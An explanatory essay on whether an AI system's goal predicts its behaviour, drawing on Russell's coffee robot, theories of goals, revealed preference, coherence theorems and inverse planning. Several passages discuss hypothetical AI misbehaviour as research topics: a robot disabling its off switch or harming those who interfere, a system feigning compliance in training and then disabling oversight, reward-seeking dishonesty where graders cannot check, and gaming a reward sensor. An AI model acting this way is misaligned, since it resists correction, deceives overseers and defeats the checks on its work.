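# Does knowing an AI system's goal constrain what it will do?

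## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a goal?

People explain what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does much as they explain what other people do, by citing a goal. They say that a chess program moved its queen because it was trying to win, or that a coding assistant ran the tests because it was trying to fix a bug. In this broad sense, a goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that people describe a system as acting to bring about. Goal attribution is describing a system this way to explain or predict its behaviour. Much writing on the risks of AI goes further and uses a future system's goal to derive what it will do, including things nobody has yet seen it do. This derivation depends on the often unstated premise that someone who knows the goal can rule out some actions, or at least consider them less likely.

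Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built the best-known prediction of this kind around a robot that someone sends out for coffee. Such a robot, he wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Nobody has to build in a survival instinct. The robot simply cannot finish the errand if someone shuts it down. Russell (2017) put this on a slide as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and later slides by Russell lay it out as two premises and a conclusion: the robot must fetch the coffee, it cannot do so if it is dead, therefore it must disable the switch. (The wider claim, that agents with very different goals would all seek means such as survival, goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

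### The vocabulary, on one robot

Suppose the robot carries coffee from a café on the ground floor of an office building to desk 12 on the fourth floor. Its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is hot coffee on desk 12. Reaching the lift and keeping the battery charged are instrumental goals, which matter only because they help get the coffee there.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee assigns 1 to hot coffee on the desk, 0.4 to cold coffee and 0 to no coffee. If it takes the lift, the coffee arrives hot, but the lift breaks down three times in ten, and then no coffee arrives. The stairs always work, but the coffee is cold by the top. The lift has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, against 0.4 for the stairs, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes the lift. If it assigned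 0.8 to cold coffee instead, it would take the stairs, although its ranking of the outcomes would be the same. When there is risk, then, an observer who knew only the ranking could not predict which route the robot would take.

A reward function looks similar but serves a different purpose. It is the scoring rule in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. It usually gives scores step by step, such as plus 10 when a cup lands on the desk, minus 1 for each minute, and minus 5 for each collision. The training process uses these scores to adjust the robot, which may never compute them again once training stops.

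Training produces a policy, which is a full rule for what the robot does in every situation, including which way it turns at each spot in the building, at each battery level, with or without a cup. A plan is much smaller. It is one particular course of action towards the goal, such as taking the east lift and then turning left. An agent's decision rule is how it turns its goal into a choice. One robot may compare all its options and take the one with the highest expected utility, while another accepts any option that scores at least 0.4. If both have the same goal and beliefs, use the original numbers and consider the stairs first, the robot that settles for 0.4 starts climbing, while the maximising robot keeps looking and finds the lift.

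### Four things that go by the name of "the goal"

People use "goal" to mean at least four things when they talk about a real AI system: the instruction they give it, the reward its developers trained it on, a representation inside it that drives its actions, and the description that best predicts its behavior.

In the office, all four senses of "goal" can coincide for months. The robot is told to bring coffee to desk 12. In training, a pressure pad on that desk triggered the reward whenever something as heavy as a full cup landed on it. A red lamp also stood on the desk throughout. Suppose the internal state that steers the robot tracks the lamp. The description "it delivers coffee to desk 12" still predicts nearly everything an observer sees.

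Then the office manager moves the lamp to desk 20, and the robot takes the coffee there. This violates the instruction and would earn no reward, since the pad is still on desk 12. The internal state steers the robot as before, and "it goes to the lamp" is now the better predictor of its behaviour. Instruction and reward can also differ, because placing a paperweight on the pad would earn full reward without delivering any coffee. The internal representation and the best predictive description can differ too. Suppose training also left the robot with a reflex that sends it back to its charger whenever the battery drops below 60 per cent. Nothing inside the robot represents a full battery as a goal. But if the battery runs low most afternoons, "stays charged, and brings coffee when convenient" will predict the robot's day better than a description based on the lamp.

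In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) worked through the same problem for an imagined future system that does AI research inside the company that built it. His candidates for its goal include the written specification, what the developers meant by the specification, a distorted version of either, reward itself, and proxies that happened to correlate with reward in training. These candidates lead to different predictions. If the specification requires honesty but the graders can check only whether the system appears honest, a system that follows the specification and one that pursues reward will behave differently in cases where the graders can't detect dishonesty.

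Kokotajlo also separates internally represented goals from what he calls "goals-according-to-intentional-stance", which are the goals that fit a system's behavior. His example is a company with a lofty mission. Its managers may well evaluate plans against the mission statement, but the company often acts as if it drops the options that obviously conflict with the mission and then chooses whichever remaining one brings the most profit, power or brand value. An outsider who had read only the mission statement could rule out a few options but couldn't predict which of the others the company would choose.

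Inferring an AI system's goal from the reward used to train it deserves particular suspicion, because it is easy to do without noticing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an ongoing dispute about this. Some researchers predict that powerful AIs will learn to pursue reward for its own sake. Others reply that reward only "chisels" context-dependent patterns of thinking into a system, and that those patterns need not be about reward.

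### A predictive description or a fact about the machinery?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account of goals as predictive descriptions. In *True Believers* (1981), he explained that one can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up or from its design, as most people do with an alarm clock. When both are impractical, an observer can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, if the delivery robot can see a sign saying that the lift is out of order, and it ought to want to get the coffee upstairs, the observer predicts that it will take the stairs.

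This procedure always depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, which says that an agent desires something if it tends to do whatever would bring that thing about, supposing its beliefs were true. If a robot that wants coffee comes to believe the café is on the roof, it will go up to the roof, even though its goal hasn't changed.

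One objection to the stance is that it fits anything. Dennett raised it himself with the example of a lectern, which one could describe as a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he answers that it adds nothing, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that are often unavailable in practice by any other method. Dennett holds that any system about which the stance yields many reliable predictions has beliefs in the fullest sense. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but he considers its success an objective matter. On AI, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency as at least good evidence of real agency, whereas *Goal-Directedness is in the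 Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that measures of goal-directedness reveal any objective property of a system.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that people attribute a goal to a system in order to predict its behaviour in new circumstances. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program plays the new game as well as anyone could, while the table loses to almost any opponent. "It is trying to win" therefore predicts how the searching program plays under the new rules but not how the table does, though no game under the old rules could have shown this difference. Shah reads the coffee remark the same way, with a human trying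 to turn the robot off as the new circumstance.

Shah had reservations about his own account. He thought "human well-being" should count as a goal, and "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he knew of no general theory that draws the line. He also saw two ways to interpret a prediction based on a goal. The prediction may rest on a fact about the agent, which achieves the goal in one new situation after another. Or it may only reflect the observer's ignorance, because "it will do whatever achieves the goal" can be the best available model of a system nobody understands yet and still be a poor one. The coffee argument is much weaker under the second interpretation.

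Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, think successful prediction is not enough. For them, a goal must be a representation inside the system that causes its behaviour. Researchers can look for such representations in language models. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied an open coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their prompts asked it to program two to four small jobs in order, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output encodes the next job before the model starts writing it. A plain-English readout of those heads, taken three tokens (word pieces) ahead, matched the coming operation more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted the same signal into an unfinished program in another programming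 language, the model carried out the same operation in different code, with a mean success rate of about 87 per cent. When they made a wider set of 250 heads draw on a different prompt's job list, the model switched to the next job on that list in about 94 per cent of cases.

Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that whether this signal is a goal depends on the definition. The evidence suggests that the model repeatedly rereads the job list, compares it with the code so far, and works out afresh what remains, rather than carrying one state along while it works. The signal doesn't qualify if a goal must be a single state that lasts until the job is done, but it does meet Fodor's condition, which was only that a goal represent its content explicitly whenever it causes behaviour. For prediction, the choice of definition may matter less than the fact, given in a footnote, that models of this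 size do not robustly keep to the job when something unexpected gets in the way. The coffee robot would need to persist despite such obstacles.

Goldstein and Levinstein see one difficulty for both camps. A language model may behave very differently when a prompt is slightly rephrased, which makes it hard to treat its outputs as means to one end, and equally hard to treat any internal state as guiding them. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour. Under either suggestion we can still speak of goals, but they are much less useful for prediction. Knowing that one instance wants to win at chess doesn't help predict what happens in tomorrow's conversation, and many different answers would please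 a user. Forecasters can also start from something other than goals. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, and predicts behaviour largely from that character's traits.

A forecaster probably doesn't need to settle whether goals should be defined by a system's structure or by its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in a certain way. Those who define goals by behaviour will probably still have to examine a system's internal structure, because nobody can observe it in every situation it might meet.

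### How tightly a goal can constrain

A goal constrains behaviour to the extent that knowing it rules out actions or makes them more or less likely. Ruling actions out is the strongest constraint. If the robot cares only about coffee on desk 12 and always takes the best option, it will not pour a good cup down the drain. But such exclusions are fragile in a capable system. The robot would pour the cup away if that were the way to get a better one. A commenter on *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* observed that a goal-directed system could temporarily adopt any behaviour it is physically capable of, for example to deceive.

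Knowing a goal usually constrains behaviour in a weaker sense, by making some actions more probable and others less. Dennett used the example of chess, where a typical position offers very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. If there are 30 legal moves, for example, an observer who doesn't know what the player is after gives each one a probability of about 3 per cent. Told that the player is trying to win, the observer might put a combined 95 per cent on six moves, or about 16 per cent each. That is nearly five times as much, but the observer still can't predict which move the player will make.

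Knowing a system's goal sometimes lets people predict the outcome but not the actions. Someone who plays worse than the chess program Stockfish 17 can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends this to AI that acts in the world, claiming that as a system gets smarter, its steps become harder to predict and the outcome becomes easier to predict. *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives the narrator to the airport by turns the narrator could not have guessed.

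The predictions in these examples depend on ability as well as a goal. Stockfish has a record of winning, and the friend knows the roads. If a system lacks the ability, knowing its goal lets us predict only that it will try. Predicting the outcome also doesn't tell us how the system will reach it, which is often what safety researchers most want to know. The person at desk 12 may be content to know that the coffee will come, but a person standing next to the off switch needs to know how the system will get it there.

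Russell's remark is an inference from an outcome to an action. The coffee must arrive, and the off switch could prevent that, so the robot will disable the switch. Besides having the goal, the robot must believe that someone may switch it off, be able to disable the switch, and choose by a rule that gives weight only to the coffee. A different final goal would also change the prediction. In the same Scientific American article, Russell proposed a robot whose purpose is to realise human values but which is uncertain what those values are. It would have a positive incentive to leave the switch intact, because a human who presses it is preventing something contrary to those values.

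### Reasoning to a goal and reasoning from it

The coffee argument runs from a goal to behaviour. Observers of a real system often have to start at the other end, with behaviour, and infer the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing so; in Russell's example a robot watches a person's morning routine and learns the value of coffee to humans. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

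P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term is a prediction from a goal, so anyone who infers a goal this way has already assumed what the agent believes, which decision rule it follows, and how it would act if it had that goal.

Suppose the delivery robot made twenty trips before the lamp moved, all to desk 12. Those trips were certain whether its goal was desk 12 or the lamp, so they don't change the odds between the two hypotheses, and two thousand such trips wouldn't either. But if we reason from the goal to the behavior, the two hypotheses predict different desks as soon as somebody moves the lamp.

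*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the same problem for trained AI systems. One system might aim for reward, another might aim for long-run power and do what training rewards in order to be deployed, and a third might have only a set of habits tuned to the training tasks. In the idealised case, all three behave identically in training, even exploiting the same loopholes in the scoring. In deployment, the power-seeking system may try to disable oversight, while the system with only habits is unlikely to pursue any unprecedented strategy competently.

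## If a goal is read off past choices, does it predict the next one?

Economists have been inferring what people want from what they choose since 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". Most economists then thought that nobody could measure utility, so a theory of demand based on it seemed to him poorly founded. Because anyone can observe what a shopper buys, Samuelson put conditions on choices and tried to derive the theory of demand from those conditions alone. Economists came to call this approach revealed preference.

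His main condition was the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if an agent chooses x when y is available, it never chooses y when x is available. A customer breaks the axiom if he buys tea on Monday when coffee is also on sale, then buys coffee on Tuesday when tea is still on sale at the same price. An economist needs only the two receipts and the price list to detect this.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, tells how the project turned into something close to its opposite. Samuelson's axiom yielded some of what ordinary utility theory implies about demand, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that further conditions on choice yield the rest. Anyone whose choices meet all these conditions behaves like someone maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Economists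 now use these tools to forecast. They fit a utility function to menus that people have already faced, and predict that on a new menu people will choose whatever the function ranks highest. (Researchers have begun to run revealed-preference tests on language models as well.)

Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices, and that nothing behind the pattern matters to economics. If the same were true of AI systems, a system's goal would be a summary of its past choices, and could be identified without looking inside the system or asking what it was for.

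### The last apple

Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the economist Amartya Sen's best-known counterexample. A fruit bowl reaches a dinner guest with one apple in it. She would enjoy the apple, but she doesn't want to look greedy, so she takes nothing. At another dinner the bowl reaches her with two apples in it, and she takes one. She could have taken an apple or nothing at both dinners, but she chose differently. That breaks the weak axiom, so a strict follower of Samuelson would have to call her inconsistent.

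Yet her aims are the same on both evenings. Suppose eating an apple is worth 1 to her and the embarrassment of taking the last one is worth −3. With one apple left, taking it is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and taking nothing is worth 0, so she takes nothing. With two left, taking one is worth 1 and taking nothing is still worth 0, so she takes one. Sen called this menu dependence, meaning that her choice between the same two options, an apple and no apple, depends on what else is on offer.

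An observer who had only seen her choose from a full bowl would know that she took an apple every time. Those choices would satisfy the weak axiom, but a forecast based on them would fail the first time the bowl ran low.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of judging choices by their internal consistency "essentially confused". Unlike two statements, two acts of taking fruit can't contradict each other by themselves; they conflict only given an aim that they jointly defeat. So nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms outside the choices. In a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen answered yes. He conceded that economists have practical reasons to keep using conditions like the weak axiom, but thought that any attempt to defend or even interpret them without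 an outside reference was bound to be flawed.

Manners are only one source of menu dependence. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described another in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant hears that the choice is steak or chicken and orders the chicken. When the waiter mentions frog's legs, the diner switches to steak. A cook who can prepare frog's legs can probably cook a steak, so the longer menu changed the diner's beliefs about the food but not the diner's tastes. In the apple example, by contrast, the guest learned nothing about apples from seeing a second one.

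Sen had also challenged the link between choices and goals on different grounds in two earlier papers. "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. Two prisoners who follow a code against betraying a partner will keep quiet. An economist who inferred their preferences from their silence would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they care about each other's sentences.

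Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's suffering makes her feel worse, so that helping also improves her own welfare. Someone acts from commitment when she helps because she thinks she ought to, whether or not she benefits. Osmani explains that Sen disputed the assumption that people choose only in pursuit of their own goals, since a commitment can limit that pursuit. Two donors may give the same sum every month, one from each motive, and their records of giving would be identical. If both were offered a way never to hear about the suffering again, the sympathetic donor would have a reason to accept it and stop giving that the committed donor would lack.

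The word "goal" can also cover commitments, if we suppose that people keep them for the satisfaction of having kept them. Osmani reports Sen's view that this is true up to a point but leaves out people who make large sacrifices because they feel they must. The broader definition also tends to be of little use for prediction. If "her goal" includes every rule she follows, then learning her goal means learning all those rules, and a few months of donations won't reveal them.

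### What the chooser believes

Choices can mislead an observer even when the agent has no manners or commitments. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will wrongly predict what Sam chooses at the next meal.

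Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the coffee robot's choices equally well. Suppose hot coffee is still worth 1 to it and it always takes the stairs. It may know that the lift works seven times in ten and value cold coffee at 0.8, which is more than the lift's expected value of 0.7. Or it may value cold coffee at only 0.4 but believe that the lift works three times in ten, which gives the lift an expected value of 0.3. Both explanations fit every trip so far, but they predict different choices if the building manager posts the true figure of seven in ten and the robot believes it. Under the first explanation the robot keeps taking the stairs, and under the second it switches to the lift.

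An observer can't solve this problem by working out the beliefs first. As Beck notes, philosophers have long known that one can derive beliefs from behaviour only if one already knows the preferences. The observer therefore needs something other than the choices to establish either the beliefs or the preferences. With a person, that may be what she says, what she has seen, or the assumption that she can tell avocado from wasabi.

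### The case for staying with choices

Several philosophers have nonetheless defended revealed preference in recent years. Christopher Clarke treats "preference" in economics as a technical term. Saying that someone prefers falafel to kebab then means only that she would choose falafel in certain circumstances, and a defender can count her beliefs among those circumstances. Francesco Guala rejected including beliefs in this way because it brings back the psychology that the theory was meant to do without.

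Thoma's defence starts with a woman who drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves steady. To give her one consistent preference ordering, an economist has to treat "coffee on a relaxed day" and "coffee before a meeting" as separate options. Thoma doubts that people have such fine-grained preferences in their heads. The woman instead has coarser desires, for the taste of coffee and for steady nerves, and on an ordinary day she doesn't think about her nerves at all. Thoma concludes that the preferences in economic models are not mental states and that economists do better to treat them as patterns in behaviour. Economists then also don't have to take sides in psychology, and their theory can cover agents that reach decisions in very different ways.

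Beck replies that economists can have those advantages while still treating preferences as inner states. They can define a preference by its causal role, as whatever inside the agent turns beliefs and options into choices of a certain kind, without saying how it works. He uses Thoma's own example to argue against her. Suppose an economist observes the woman only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice the economist sees. It summarizes those choices correctly but misdescribes what produces them, because it omits any mechanism that responds to meetings. It therefore wrongly predicts that she will order coffee on the day of a meeting, when she orders tea.

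I think this is the decisive exchange for anyone who wants to predict a single agent.

An accurate summary of an AI system's past choices does not by itself give a reason to expect the next choice to match. That reason has to come from a claim about what produces the choices, and that claim can be wrong.

Another objection is that if a preference is only a choice, then "she chose coffee because she prefers it" amounts to "she chose coffee because she chose coffee". Kate Vredenburgh answers with a theory of causation on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Beck tests this on a woman who picks coffee over tea and would also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If she were made to take tea in the first choice, with nothing else in her changed, she would still pick the coin toss for coffee. Changing what goes on inside her would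 alter both choices, which suggests that the inner mechanism causes both. Vredenburgh can reply that changing the context changes the choice. Beck accepts that, but points out that the relevant context often includes what people expect of one another, and expectations are psychological too.

### Redescribing the apple

The standard way to reconcile the dinner guest's choices with the weak axiom is to describe her options in more detail. At the first dinner she turned down "the last apple", and at the second she took "an apple with another left in the bowl". These are different options, so she never reversed a choice between the same two things.

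The repair is reasonable and describes her better than "an apple" did, but it requires someone to decide which differences count. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in the description whenever the agent's choice would depend on whether she believed it was present. Beck objects that these are the features her motives track, so the rule implicitly uses information about her motives. Prediction raises a further problem, because an observer who has seen only full bowls doesn't yet know that the number of apples matters to her. The colour of the fruit, the day of the week and the name of the host also varied, and the record gives the observer no more reason to distinguish the options by number than by host.

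To be safe, the observer could include every detail of the situation in the description of each option. One option would then be "the last apple at the Hendersons' on 3 March", which she will never face again, so no later choice can conflict with what she did about it. Everyone would then satisfy the weak axiom whatever they did, and the axiom would no longer link one choice to another.

### A utility function for any behaviour

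Rohin Shah took this to its limit in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Let h be the whole history of the world up to some moment and a an action open to the agent. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows its policy scores 1 on U at every step, and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises U. This construction works for any policy, including that of a robot that only twitches or an agent whose action after each history was drawn at random.

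U does not predict the delivery robot's next choice. Suppose the robot can go to desk 12, go to desk 20 or stay on its charger each morning, and it has gone to desk 12 on all twenty mornings so far. U assigns 1 to desk 12 on each of those mornings, but it could assign 1 to any of the three actions on the twenty-first and still fit the record. For the next ten mornings there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of actions, and for each of them some version of U fits the past and makes that sequence optimal. To pick the right version, an observer would already need to know what the robot will do. Attributing a desire to stay put to Dennett's lectern has the same defect.

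Shah was answering an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, set out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A diner might prefer onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a preferred pizza. After three swaps, the diner would have the original pizza and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The argument is that a highly capable agent would presumably not lose resources this way, so we should expect it to act as though it maximised expected utility. Many writers on AI risk added that maximisers of expected utility will seek resources and resist being switched off.

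Shah disputed that last step. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility, for the function U, but it seeks nothing. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, and cannot by itself support a prediction about off switches. Shah did not deny that people might build agents with dangerous goals, but that claim needs evidence about people and their methods.

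### Simple goals, and goals about states of the world

One response is to exclude functions like U, perhaps by allowing only simple ones. Shah thought that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. One way to make "simple" precise is to measure the length of the description. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and searches for the twitch that scores highest on U, so including a utility function only makes the description longer. For a good chess program, "it picks moves that lead to checkmate" is far shorter than a list of its moves, and it also applies to positions that nobody has seen yet.

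Choosing the simplest function that fits does restore prediction, but it assumes that the agent's real aims are simple, which the choices can't confirm. The simplest function that fits the dinner guest's choices at well-stocked tables is a liking for apples, and the simplest for Thoma's coffee drinker on days without meetings is a liking for coffee. Both fail at the first choice where the omitted detail matters. Inverse reinforcement learning has a related problem, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A 2026 essay, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, doubts that simple functions describe present-day language models well.

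Another restriction would allow only preferences over states of the world at a single moment. Richard Ngo examined it in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This isn't odd if the traveller cares about whole histories, since some people like round trips. But a traveller who cares only about the current city has spent $150 to end up where they started, so calling the choices incoherent has some meaning again.

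Ngo found two faults with the restriction. First, it excludes goals that people have, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world might not show whether that had happened. Second, the restriction doesn't work even in the travel case, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, so the final state differs from the initial one. People ignore such differences because they find them trivial, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had compared, though he stood by the general argument.

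Sen's guest is also a problem for the restriction. If the host presses the last apple on her, she may accept it gladly. She would have an apple and the bowl would be empty whether she accepted it or grabbed it, but she cares how she gets it. Sen used the term "comprehensive outcome" for a result together with the process that led to it. An observer who recorded only results would miss the difference between the two cases.

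### Is there pressure to become coherent?

In reply to Shah, Katja Grace accepts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that every sequence of actions maximises something. But she argues that a consideration can matter without ruling anything out, if it makes some behaviour more likely. She also points out that an outsider's ability to rationalise an agent's actions doesn't make the agent coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has.

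Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to get morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. Some utility function rates this sequence above all others. But suppose the program wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these wants differently from one offer to the next. Then by its own standards it is wasting a dollar a week. Both the program and its makers have a reason to fix this flaw, and a rival program without it has an advantage.

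Grace expects such corrections to stay close to where the agent started. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. It will also usually pursue its aims more effectively, because it stops working against itself. But Grace notes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans coherent. The argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond its tendencies to act.

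So Grace gives a forecaster a modest reason to expect less waste over time, but this doesn't help someone who has only the record of choices. Two gym assistants could make the same three purchases, one confused and the other content, and only the confused one would be under pressure to change. An observer can't tell them apart without knowing what they want.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can also appeal to training. Reinforcement learning scores a system on its results, so a system that ran in circles would score badly, and training would remove any preference for circular histories. This is plausible for systems that developers train hard on long tasks. But defenders who argue this way concede Shah's point, because their prediction rests on facts about the training and scoring, and the theorems about utility add little.

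The theorems may not support the step from avoiding losses to maximising utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must be vulnerable to money pumps. People who make this claim usually cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation exactly when they meet four axioms, but that theorem is not about exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

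Thornley's counterexample to completeness is an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. It may still prefer neither, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A money pump could exploit this gap if the agent swapped the egg and a dollar for the album, then swapped the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. The agent can avoid this by never taking an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against a preference to follow this rule if it knows what trades are coming, can reason ahead and has transitive strict preferences.

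In the last trade, the agent keeps an album when it could have had a Fabergé egg, though it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It refuses the egg because of an offer it turned down earlier, much as the dinner guest refused because of what was left in the bowl. An observer who watched only the last trade might wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the album.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He looked for an exploitation argument behind each of the four axioms and found none for continuity, which requires, roughly, that a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking for a gain. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, and the same amount to avoid any smaller risk of it. This may be strange, but it does not guarantee a loss. An AI system that assigned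 infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might behave this way. Bales also asked whether it would help to know that a system acts as though it maximised expected utility. He suggested that working out what sort of goals an advanced system is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modelling how it decides.

A function over actions can be informative when someone fixes it in advance. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes a trading agent that cares only about profit, and a second agent built to copy only its legal trades. The second agent scores 1 for making the trade the first would make if that trade is legal, 1 for making no trade if it is illegal, and 0 for anything else. This function has the same form as Shah's U, but it supports a definite forecast that the second agent will make no illegal trades, provided that training instils it.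 The essay leaves open how anyone could confirm that such a preference would last in a much more capable system. Trading records would be little help, because the two agents would make the same trades in any month when breaking the law offered no extra profit.

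## How many different plans fit a single goal?

Predicting an agent's next choice requires some model of how it chooses. Cognitive scientists have built such models on computers, mostly to study how people work out what others are trying to do. Their method, inverse planning, combines Bayes' rule with an explicit model of how an agent acts on its goal to infer which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

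### Inverse planning step by step

Suppose the delivery robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor divided into a five-by-five grid, and moves one square at a time. An observer knows that it is heading for either the bottom-right or the top-right corner. Before the robot moves, the observer gives each goal a probability, called the prior. Without other information, the observer might give each goal 50 per cent.

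The observer then needs a model of how the robot acts if it has a given goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, used this rule, known as a Boltzmann policy:

P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(βQ)

Q is the value the agent can expect if it takes the action and then continues towards the goal. Moving reduces this value in the model, so an action that keeps to a short route has a higher Q than one that leads away from it. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0, the agent picks every action equally often, whatever its goal. When β is very large, it almost always takes the best action, and if two actions tie for best, it takes each about half the time.

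Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the robot takes the best route after its first move. If its goal is the bottom-right corner, the whole trip takes 4 steps when it starts by moving right and 6 when it starts by moving up, so Q is −4 for right and −6 for up. With β = 1, it moves right with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 88 per cent. If its goal is the top-right corner, the trip takes 8 steps either way, so it moves right with probability 50 per cent.

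Now the robot moves right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it wants the bottom-right corner rises from 50 per cent to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64 per cent. With β = 0.1 the same move would raise it only to 52 per cent, and with a very large β it would raise it to 67 per cent. The three cases differ only in how the observer assumes the robot acts on a goal. To forecast the next step, the observer predicts what the robot would do under each goal and weights those predictions by the updated probabilities.

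### Dots in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving around a grid with three lettered goals and a wall. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 clips, a model in which the agent had one fixed goal correlated with the average ratings at 0.82. A model in which the agent could occasionally change its goal correlated at 0.97.

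People's ratings depended on routes the dot could have taken but didn't. If the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought the dot was less likely to be heading for goal B, because the route to B through the gap was shorter. When the wall was solid, the same steps didn't make B seem less likely.

A crude rule that considered only the dot's latest move scored 0.96, which makes the score of 0.97 less impressive. It failed mainly on clips where the latest move fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier route made one of them more likely.

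In another experiment, 23 people watched the dot reach a visible goal, sometimes by way of the same out-of-the-way square from several different starting points. They then rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point, the direct one or the one through that square. The single-goal model always predicted the direct route, and its predictions had a correlation of −0.03 with people's answers, so knowing the dot's destination didn't help predict which route people expected. A model that allowed for one subgoal on the way reached a correlation of 0.96. This model gave goals with a subgoal a lower prior, because some sequence of subgoals will fit any path.

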